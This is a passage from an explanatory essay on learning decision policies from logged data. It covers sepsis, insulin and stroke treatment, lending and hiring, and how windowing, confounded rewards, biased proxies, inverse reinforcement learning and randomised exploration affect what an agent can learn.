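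Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight, does not solve the problem either. With 25 actions, there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences after four steps, far more than there are patients. Most sequences in the data therefore occur in only one patient, whose weight divided by the total for that sequence is always 1. The balance score stops getting worse with more steps only because the weights no longer adjust the data.

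Clipping can affect policy evaluation in the same way. If the weights of all patients who match the new policy reach the limit, the estimate becomes the unweighted average of those patients' outcomes. As the U-shaped graphs showed, that average can make even a useless policy look good.

Passing the check wouldn't prove much either. Spear and colleagues say balance is necessary but not sufficient for a valid estimate, yet they also call the check a test for hidden confounding, which seems too generous. Weights based on the correct probabilities given the recorded information will balance that information even if other factors influenced the clinicians. If the log omits severity, the 1,000 patients all look identical, so they pass the check perfectly even though the estimate is wrong by 14 percentage points.

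### Running the system beside clinicians

Imperial College London, where several of the AI Clinician's designers work, has registered studies that go beyond old records. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* entry describes a "passive evaluation" of the system in intensive-care units, lasting about 19 months. A follow-up would run the system in real time, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* page lists it as observational and not yet enrolling. Such studies can show whether the software works on live data and how often clinicians agree with it. But an observational study doesn't assign patients to treatment based on the system's advice, so it can't settle whether following that advice would save lives.

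## When the logged time, outcome or choice misstates what happened

The methods in the last few sections assume that the recorded state came before the treatment and that the recorded outcome measures what the treatment achieved. Methods for inferring people's goals from a log also assume that people chose what they wanted. All three assumptions can fail even when every number in the original record is correct.

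### A window that contains its own result

Staff and monitors record measurements at irregular times, so researchers usually divide the record into windows of equal length and summarise each one. If a training example pairs the average blood pressure from noon to 4 p.m. with a treatment started during those hours, the average includes readings taken after the treatment began. The situation the agent is supposed to respond to then already includes some of the treatment's effect.

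Suppose severity in the earlier example of 1,000 patients shows up as low blood pressure. At noon, severe patients have a pressure of 60 and mild patients 75. Clinicians again treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, starting at 1 p.m., and treatment immediately raises pressure by 20. From noon to 4 p.m., a treated severe patient spends one hour at 60 and three hours at 80, for an average of 75, which is the same as an untreated mild patient's average.

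| Average pressure, noon to 4 p.m. | Patients | Treatment | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 severe | None | 40% |
| 75 | 450 severe | All treated | 60% |
| 75 | 450 mild | None | 90% |
| 90 | 50 mild | All treated | 95% |

An agent trained on this log has to act at noon, when it sees a pressure of either 60 or 75. At 75, treatment appears to lower survival from 90% to 60%, so a value learner withholds it. At 60, the log contains no treated patients, so a cautious learner also withholds it. Nobody gets treated, and 65% survive. A clone treats half of the mild patients and none of the severe ones, and 66.25% survive. Under the clinicians, 74.25% survived. The bedside record contained everything needed to avoid this, but the pairing hid a recorded factor and removed the overlap.

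The usual fix is to pair each state with the treatment given in the next time window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) labels the window boundaries t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and defines the state sₖ using measurements up to tₖ₊₁ and the action aₖ as the treatment given between tₖ₊₁ and tₖ₊₂. In the example, the average from 8 a.m. to noon goes with the treatment from noon to 4 p.m. Severe patients then appear at 60 and mild ones at 75, and both groups include treated and untreated patients. A value learner would treat everyone, and 77.5% would survive.

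### When the repair puts the treatment first

The shift works in the example because the severe patients already had low pressure before noon. If their pressure had fallen at ten past twelve, the morning average would be 75 for everybody, and the log would again show 1,000 identical patients.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin. Among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin, they found each case where a glucose reading led to a change in the dose. After they divided the records into windows and applied the shift, more than 70% of these pairs appeared in the wrong order. Suppose a nurse sees high glucose at 1:10 p.m. and raises the insulin at 1:25. The shifted log pairs the higher dose with the morning's normal glucose and places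 the high reading after it, so an agent could learn that insulin raises glucose.

Staff usually react quickly, so a reading and the response to it tend to fall in the same window. If the response always comes 15 minutes after the reading, and readings come at random times, both fall in the same one-hour window 75% of the time and the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Wider windows also hide dangerously high and low readings by averaging them with the rest, and merge several decisions into one.

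To test how this affects an agent, Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random, then logged the decisions of an agent that had learned by trial and error and acted as the clinician. They trained new agents by cloning, IQL and CQL on four versions of this log: the original, one with a decision every ten minutes, one with two-hour windows and one with four-hour windows.

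When trained on the original timings, IQL and CQL did much better than the simulated clinician. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. Two-hour windows were less harmful, but no agent trained on them beat the clinician.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem, because it used the same distorted records as the training. When Frost and colleagues applied it to the windowed logs, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved in the simulator. On the original log, its estimates for IQL and CQL were reasonably accurate.

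The ten-minute version kept the order of events, but agents trained on it still performed worse. Such an agent learns to choose doses as if it could correct them ten minutes later. If it can't change the dose for two hours, a dose meant to be brief continues much too long. These agents also did badly when they could act every ten minutes, probably because this version split a two-hour infusion into 12 decisions, each with its own chance of error.

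These results may not carry over exactly to hospitals. The simulator has far fewer measurements than a real record, so losing detail may do more damage in the simulator. Its intervals also did not depend on the patients' condition, but real staff return sooner to a patient who looks worse. But few studies would have detected the problem. In Frost and colleagues' review of 50 healthcare studies, 43 resampled their data, and only three tested a model prospectively on people.

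Shorter time steps are one remedy. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the learning method used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed when the method learned that estimate during training. Shorter steps make evaluation harder because importance sampling multiplies a ratio for every step, and an 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps. Sun and Tang had to cap the importance weights to compare step sizes, so the ranking is tentative.

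Another option is to keep the real intervals. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, criticise the practice of forcing medical decisions into equal steps and propose using semi-Markov models, which allow the time between decisions to vary. If the next decision comes τ hours later, the Q-learning target becomes

r + γ^τ × max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)

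where r now includes all the reward received during those τ hours. With γ = 0.99 per hour, the value of the next situation counts for 99.7% if it comes 15 minutes later and 94% if it comes six hours later. The agents in the insulin trial that beat the clinician used this approach. It relies on accurate timestamps, and a hospital order may carry the time when a doctor typed it instead of the time when a nurse gave the drug.

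### Predicting sepsis after the doctor has found it

A prediction can look accurate because it comes too late to be useful. Epic, which makes hospital records software, developed a model to warn staff about sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, the developers defined the onset of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals most need warnings about the cases clinicians miss.

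Fahad Kamran and others at the University of Michigan tested the model at different points in patients' stays. As Becker's Hospital Review reports, it correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the test included predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions. When a doctor orders a test for sepsis, the order appears in the record, and a model that uses it can raise an alarm about something the doctor already suspects.

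### An outcome that mostly reflects how ill patients were

An outcome recorded at the right time can still measure the wrong thing. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents to choose drugs for stroke patients and found that their apparent improvement on doctors' decisions depended on how the reward accounted for patients' initial severity.

The study used data from 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. The agent, trained with CQL, chose among six options that combined drugs against blood clots with statins, which lower cholesterol. Its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). The standard reward was minus one-sixth of this score, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. A second version also penalised any marked worsening in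 the first 72 hours.

Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the agent's advantage over the doctors at 0.0069 with the standard reward (p = 0.048) and 0.0101 with the extra penalty for worsening (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even the larger apparent gain is only about 0.06 points. But because the p-value was so small, another researcher might have reported that the agent had found a better treatment policy.

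The trouble is that severe strokes leave people more disabled whatever drugs they get. Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features that excluded treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was

−(actual score − predicted score) / 6

This is called residualising the reward. A patient expected to score 4 who scores 3 now earns +0.17 instead of −0.5, and a patient expected to score 1 who scores 1 earns 0.

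Rhee then tested every combination of two changes to the reward, and the table shows the agent's estimated advantage under each. Rhee describes the second change as residualising the penalty for early worsening, but the reported effects match a comparison of rewards with and without the penalty.

| Three-month outcome | No penalty for early worsening | Penalty for early worsening |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
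| Residualised | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

Residualising the outcome lowered the estimate by about 0.004 without the penalty and 0.017 with it. Rhee attributes the larger drop to severity, which makes both early worsening and later disability more likely, so the version with the penalty counts severity twice. When Rhee residualised the penalty as well, the advantage was +0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no improvement.

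The paper's headline figure, that severity in the final outcome accounts for 218.6% of the change, is less informative than it sounds because residualising only the outcome overshot the net change. It moved the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, more than twice the net change from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The confidence interval for −0.0065 excludes zero, so with that reward the agent looked worse than the doctors. Depending on the reward, the agent's policy can look better than the doctors', worse or no different on the same records.

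The residualised reward also leaves out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, which may explain part of the drop. A second test used disability after one year in 35,744 patients and left these terms out of both versions. The estimate still fell from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843).

### Why the E-value gave no warning

Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the +0.0101 result. The E-value, also used in the vasopressin study, measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. A value of 18.37 would normally be reassuring, but Rhee explains that E-values concern unrecorded factors that influence both treatment and outcome. Here severity was recorded, and it affected the result through the reward.

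There is a simpler reason to ignore this E-value. The formula needs a risk ratio, and the study has only a difference in average reward. Rhee therefore used

risk ratio = exp(estimated advantage / its standard error)

which mostly measures how precise the estimate is. A trivial advantage can get an enormous E-value if the estimate varies little between test runs. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and shows that other ways of calculating the standard error give E-values of 36 and 302 for the same result. An advantage of 0.06 points on a disability scale can't require a confounder that strong.

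### What residualising can and can't fix

Residualising changes the result for the 1,000 patients if the log includes severity. Under the clinicians' policy, 58% of severe patients and 90.5% of mild patients survive, so these are the predicted survival rates. On average, survival is 2.25 percentage points higher than predicted among treated patients and 2.25 points lower among untreated patients. Treatment therefore appears to raise survival by 4.5 points, whereas in the raw comparison it appeared to lower it by 21.5.

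The sign is now right, but the true benefit is 12.5 points. Clinicians treated 90% of severe patients, so the prediction for severe patients already includes most of the benefit of treatment, and subtracting the prediction removes that benefit too. The share that survives is

average variance of treatment among similar patients / overall variance of treatment

which here is 0.09/0.25, or 36%. In the stroke data, Rhee puts it at 73% for statins, so residualising could hide up to 27% of a real effect. In a check with artificial effects of known size, the method recovered 74–77% of them. Correcting the estimate of +0.0033 for this loss raises it only to about +0.0045, although the correction assumes that treatment helps everyone equally.

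Residualising does nothing if the log omits severity, because every patient gets the same prediction. It is also unnecessary if the log includes severity and the learner uses it properly, because subtracting the same number from the outcomes of treated and untreated patients with the same severity leaves the difference between them unchanged. The large changes in Rhee's estimates therefore suggest that the original learner hadn't fully adjusted for severity. This may be partly because the agent used only 421 features, while the prediction model used 743. As Rhee says, residualising can test how robust a result is but can't establish the true effect of a treatment.

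Three-month disability is also an indirect measure of how well these drugs work, because they mainly prevent another stroke and do less to help people recover from the first. A separate analysis of recurrent strokes found no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared. There may simply be little to learn from the log, since these hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely.

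### Cost as a measure of need

The recorded outcome can also favour one group of people over another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

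Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. If a given illness leads to $10,000 of care in one group and $8,000 in another, and cost rises in proportion to illness, people in the second group must be 25% sicker to get the same cost-based score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

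The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem. More data on costs would not have helped. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with other measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of the real goal, even if it covers only some patients.

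### Opposite goals behind the same choices

Survival, disability and cost all leave out part of what people care about. Developers could instead try to infer the goal, expressed as a reward, from the choices people made. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.

People often choose things for reasons other than wanting them. A commuter who cycles because the car is being repaired looks the same in a log of journeys as one who enjoys cycling. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that when a log omits part of the situation, the reward inferred from it can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

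People also make mistakes, and this turns out to be a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two parts: a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy

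π = p(R)

and wants to recover R. Now define a reversed planner, −p, that does for any reward what p would do for its opposite. Giving the reversed planner the reversed reward produces

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the two reversals cancel out. A chess player who wins nearly every game may want to win and choose moves well. The same games are equally compatible with a player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst possible moves for losing. Watching more games doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains.

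Any reward can fit any behaviour if there are no limits on how the planner turns rewards into actions. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing and acts out of habit, or from one who wants only to do exactly what they do and so never makes a mistake.

All these explanations predict the same human behaviour, but the difference between them matters once an agent takes over the goal, because a competent agent that adopts R will do the opposite of one that adopts −R. For example, when doctors withdraw vasopressors from a dying patient, an observer could conclude that they want to keep the patient comfortable, or that they want the patient to survive but are choosing the wrong treatment. The first explanation is right if the doctors are providing comfort care, but the second would be right if they had misread the monitor.

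### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Any explanation can generate the policy with one short extra instruction: apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore never much more complex than any explanation of it.
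2. Starting from the policy, a short program can build an explanation such as "this person wants only to do exactly what they do". These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two short instructions, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the real one.
4. The explanation we would consider reasonable also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the reasonable explanation is probably more complex than the empty ones.

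Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. They conjecture the fourth and support it with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to describe many such biases precisely, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational.

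The fourth step is the weakest. If human behaviour does come from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest description of it may include them. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to generate the policy in the same way and then add something. So the reasonable explanation can be the simplest one available even if it is very complex.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other could still differ enough to matter. A common simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the two reversals in step 3 add ten bits, the opposite goal becomes about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and some languages might make the reversed version shorter. I would not want a hospital to rely on such a difference to choose between saving patients and killing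 them.

Another objection is that the argument is too strong, because it would also stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. This objection has some merit, but many predictions in physics are the same wherever physicists draw the line between the two. An agent that acts on a person's goals, however, has to distinguish those goals from the person's mistakes correctly.

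### What an observer has to know about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. An agent would need some of these assumptions too.

The most common assumption is that people usually choose well but make random errors:

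P(a | x) ∝ exp(β × Q(x, a))

Here Q(x, a) is the value of the action to the person, and β is a positive number that is larger for people who make fewer errors. The model rules out the chess player who wants to lose, since it always makes better moves more likely. If a doctor chooses treatment A over treatment B nine times in ten, the difference in value multiplied by β is ln 9, or about 2.2. We can't tell from the log whether the doctor has a mild preference and chooses carefully or a strong preference and chooses carelessly, but the model assigns A the higher value either way.

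*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes extra conditions that can let an analyst identify the reward exactly. One is that the analyst already knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation, which gives the reward scale a fixed reference point.

The assumption that errors are random fails when people repeat a mistake, because each repetition counts as further evidence that they wanted the result. Partial knowledge of the mistakes can help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or learning how they fall short improved estimates of their goals. It also notes that these studies assume people's behaviour stays the same over time, which is doubtful for a doctor who is still learning.

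An incorrect model of people's mistakes can make the estimates worse. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work showing that assuming a fixed model of irrationality can help or hinder, and argues that it may be impossible to identify the bias itself by watching people. For example, a person who gives gains 1.5 times their proper weight chooses exactly like an unbiased person for whom the gains are 1.5 times as large. The paper also notes that developers often train reward models for AI systems on people's choices between answers, assuming that those choices reflect what people really prefer.

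### When past hiring stands in for merit

Hiring records show how much depends on knowing the bias. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman with a given pair of qualifications, and

log odds of choosing the man = β × (his merit − her merit) + bias

If the recruiter chooses the man three times as often as the woman, the right-hand side is ln 3, or about 1.1. The record of choices fits three explanations: he is the better candidate and there is no bias, the two are equally good and prejudice triples his odds, or she is the better candidate and prejudice multiplies his odds by five. An analyst who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, but one who guessed too low would still underrate the woman, and one who guessed too high would underrate the man.

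Amazon had this problem with an experimental program that rated job applicants, Reuters reported in 2018. The program learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon changed the program to treat those terms neutrally, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually disbanded the team.

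## What new data can settle that the log cannot

Amazon would have had to hire some of the applicants it rejected to learn how they would have done in the job. For many of the failures described so far, a larger log likewise doesn't help, but a modest amount of a different kind of data might.

### Approving some applicants at random

In the loan example, 14% of the borrowers the officer approved defaulted, but 30% of all 1,000 applicants with the same file would have. Suppose the bank now approves some applicants with this file by lottery, ignoring the officer's opinion. To estimate a 30% default rate to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs

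n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323 loans

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many applicants. The bank doesn't need to know what happened at the interviews, because the lottery doesn't depend on them.

The bank can get the same precision more cheaply by holding the lottery only among applicants the officer would refuse, 46% of whom would default. They make up half of all applicants, so an error of 10 percentage points in their estimated default rate shifts the overall estimate by only 5, and about 100 random approvals are enough. At $1,000 earned per repaid loan and $4,000 lost per default, these loans would lose about $130,000. A lottery among all applicants would cost about $210,000, since the officer would have refused half of the 323 winners. Either lottery costs less than the $500,000 the bank lost by trusting the log. If the bank only wants to know whether the refused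 applicants default more often than the break-even rate of 20%, about 30 loans would usually be enough.

The online lender Monedo approved 1,967 microloans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of them went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of missed payments, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way. Monedo usually approves 20–40% of applicants, according to the paper, so if the two sets of loans are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it refused would have failed to pay.

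The random loans also made it possible to test the methods lenders use when they have no such sample. Of nine methods for correcting a model trained only on approved applicants, five did worse overall than no correction. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, lowered the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Estimates of that share based only on approved applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

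A lender that can absorb a thousand bad microloans probably can't absorb a thousand bad mortgages. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how often a lender makes exploratory loans and how far below the normal cut-off it will lend. The lender still learns nothing about applicants below that lower limit.

Insurers have a similar problem, because they usually investigate only claims that look suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud, and suggests selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. This method worked in simulations, but testing it on real data would require fully investigating a random set of claims.

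Software that makes many small decisions can randomise continuously. Suppose a system follows its usual rule 92% of the time, tosses a coin between two actions the other 8%, and records the probability of each action it takes. The usual action then has a probability of 96% and the other 4%. Importance sampling can use these probabilities directly, so nobody has to estimate the behaviour policy, and hidden reasons for a choice can't distort the comparison. In 10,000 decisions, the less usual action appears about 400 times, which is enough to estimate any success rate to within 5 points. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, randomising 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by about 0.5%. The effect on the cash it collected is unknown.

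Even in randomised logs, few records match a new policy over a long sequence of decisions, a problem the AI Clinician also had. If the policy differs from the usual rule at only one of 18 steps, about 2% of records will match it, and if it differs at every step, none will. Randomised logs are therefore good for testing small changes to a policy, which a developer can then build on.

A hospital can randomise treatment by running a trial. For the 1,000 patients whose severity nobody recorded, a trial with about 400 similar patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 77.5% survival with treatment and 65% without. It would also distinguish this hospital from the second one, where the treatment is harmful but the log is identical. More patients would die during the trial, because 71.25% survive when a coin decides, compared with 74.25% under the clinicians, a difference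 of 12 deaths among 400 patients. If the hospital then treated everyone, it would prevent as many deaths within about 370 patients. But it can't know this in advance, and doctors can justify the coin toss only if they are honestly unsure which option is better.

### Recording what the person was about to do

A lottery removes the influence of whatever the person deciding knew, and sometimes that knowledge is valuable. After the lottery, an agent that sees only the file knows that 30% of these applicants default, so it refuses them all and the bank earns nothing. The officer earned $150,000 from the same applicants. If the bank records the officer's verdict before the lottery, it finds that 14% of the applicants the officer would approve default, compared with 46% of the others. The agent should then follow the officer's verdict, because the verdict reflects information from the unrecorded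 interview.

A person's intention can be useful even when it is consistently wrong. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a hypothetical casino with two slot machines. Without realising it, gamblers choose between the machines according to whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino knows this and sets the payouts accordingly. The four situations below are equally common.

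| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

In a log of people playing as they please, both machines pay out 15% of the time. If an inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, both pay out 30% of the time. Neither result gives a reason to prefer one machine. But a gambler who always switches to the other machine at the last moment wins 45% of the time. An agent can achieve this rate without knowing about drink or lights, as long as it knows which machine the gambler was about to play.

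The log can't reveal the 45%, because everybody in it played the machine they intended to play. With two machines and an inspector's test, an analyst can work it out by subtraction. Half of the gamblers intend to play machine 2, and they win on it 15% of the time. If the other half would win on it with probability q, then

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × q = 30%

and q is 45%. With three machines, the same equation would contain two unknown numbers, one for each group that intended to play something else. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in general no combination of ordinary logs and ordinary trials is then enough without further assumptions. Somebody has to override people's choices some of the time while keeping a record of what they had chosen:

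1. The person decides, and the system stores the decision before anyone acts on it.
2. For a fixed number of cases, the system picks the action at random.
3. The analyst averages the outcomes separately for each pair of intended and actual actions.
4. After that, the system takes whichever action has the best average for the person's intention.

The old log still reduces the amount of new data needed, since it already covers the pairs in which the intended action and the action taken are the same. In simulations of the casino, a standard learning algorithm that ignored intentions won about 150 fewer times per 1,000 plays than a player who knew everything. An algorithm that used intentions won 11 fewer times, and one that also started from the log won about one fewer.

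In the casino, the agent only has to reverse the human's choice. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) gives an example in which the agent and the human each know a different useful fact. The agent sees S, and the human acts on U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the reward for action 1, and action 0 earns the same amount with the opposite sign.

| S | U | Reward for action 1 | Human's choice | Agent alone | Agent told the human's choice |
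|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward | | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The best rule is to follow the human when S is 1 and do the opposite when S is 0. Wang and colleagues call this a super policy, and prove that the best such policy never does worse than either the human or the best agent that ignores the human. But it may not do better. If the human's choice matched U only 70% of the time, the agent would gain nothing from knowing that choice.

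With two actions, knowing what the person intended improves the agent's decision only if the better action depends on that intention. Among the 1,000 patients, treatment would raise survival from 45% to 63.5% for those the clinicians meant to treat and from 85% to 91.5% for the others, so the agent should treat everyone, whatever the clinicians intended.

Wang and colleagues also show how to learn a super policy without overriding anybody, using two proxies for the hidden factor, like the nurse's and triage scores in the earlier example. The nurse would give 130 of the 500 untreated patients a high score and 370 a low one. Applying the bridge function from that example gives

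(130 × 0.483 + 370 × 1.067) / 500 = 91.5%

which is exactly how many of them would have survived with treatment. But this relies on the same assumptions about the scores, which random overrides avoid.

Random overrides are practical only when there are few actions. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 treatments, which makes 625 pairs of intended and actual treatment, and the log covers only the 25 pairs in which the two match. A hospital would need about 320 patients for each of the other 600 pairs, or about 190,000 patients in each of the system's 750 states.

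The other drawback is that a person has to keep making decisions for as long as the agent is in use. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee treat this as a trade-off between performance and autonomy, and show how to plan with a limit on how often the agent may ask the person. A car might consult its driver for at most 10% of the journey. The answers also have to stay as informative as they were during training. A driver who has not been watching the road, or a doctor who expects the machine to overrule them, may give a careless answer.

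### Letting the agent see what its own actions do

An agent can also collect data by acting. DAgger does this by having an expert label the situations the agent reaches. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to get some of the same benefit for language-model agents without rewards or further expert help.

The researchers started with a log of expert demonstrations. For each situation in the log, the agent proposed several actions the expert hadn't taken, tried them, and recorded what happened next. An agent learning to book flights might enter an impossible date and get an error message. In one method, the agent first learned to predict the result of each action, then trained on the demonstrations. In the other, it compared the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better,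 and trained on the explanations together with the demonstrations.

The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the three models tested. The search row instead gives a score for overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Demonstrations alone | With prediction of results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
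| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Use of software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat demonstrations alone for all three models on all eight benchmarks, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, an agent trained on its own experience and an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one trained on all the demonstrations alone. The advantage also remained after reinforcement learning in the three environments where the researchers tested this.

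Seeing the consequences of actions that are missing from the log seems to help. Extra training on explanations doesn't account for the improvement. When the model explained the expert's actions without first trying any alternatives, its success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. The researchers gave each method the same number of training steps.

However, the agent's attempts start from situations the expert reached, so the agent learns the first consequence of a mistake but not how to recover ten steps later. The method that uses explanations assumes that the expert's action was better than the agent's alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found that its gains levelled off when the agent tried many alternatives, partly because some of them would have succeeded too. And if the expert's choice depended on something the agent can't see, such as an order file, the agent may invent a reason for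 that choice.

Trying several actions from the same point requires an environment that can be reset. A copy of a shopping site can be, but a real purchase may be hard to undo, and a doctor can't return a patient to the starting point to try a different dose.

### When clinicians see the agent's advice

Where experiments like these are too dangerous, a hospital might let the agent advise while clinicians keep making the decisions. This protects patients from some of the agent's mistakes, but it also changes what the clinicians do.

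*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians. Each physician read four to six written descriptions of difficult sepsis cases and chose a treatment for each, with AI advice on all but one randomly selected case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Weighted importance sampling on old hospital records had scored the AI system higher than clinicians overall, but not clearly higher in complex cases like these.

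The advice took one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. The combined result for physicians and the system is therefore poor evidence of how the system would do alone, and a hospital's satisfaction with the advice is not a reason to remove the physician.

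The physicians chose the system's recommended plan in 26.8% of cases when they saw it and in 8.0% when they didn't. The increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice. The experiment used written cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller on a ward. But if it were the same there, about 70% of the treatments in the new log that matched the advice (18.8 of 26.8 percentage points) would have been chosen because of it. A clone trained on that log would learn the old system's recommendations as if clinicians had reached them independently. Agreement between the clinicians and the system would also more than triple, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the system was right.

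Deleting the entries that match the advice would not recover the physicians' own policy, because they also adapted advice without accepting it. When the recommendation was poor, the share who chose a plan close to it, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors, rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). These plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the advice. A log that records only the final treatment therefore mixes human and machine judgement even within a single decision.

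To distinguish the two, the hospital has to record what the system advised, which version was running, and whether the clinician saw the advice. Asking clinicians for a decision before they see the advice would record what they intended to do on their own, but would add some time to every case. Withholding the advice in a random share of cases, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, would keep producing examples of unaided decisions.

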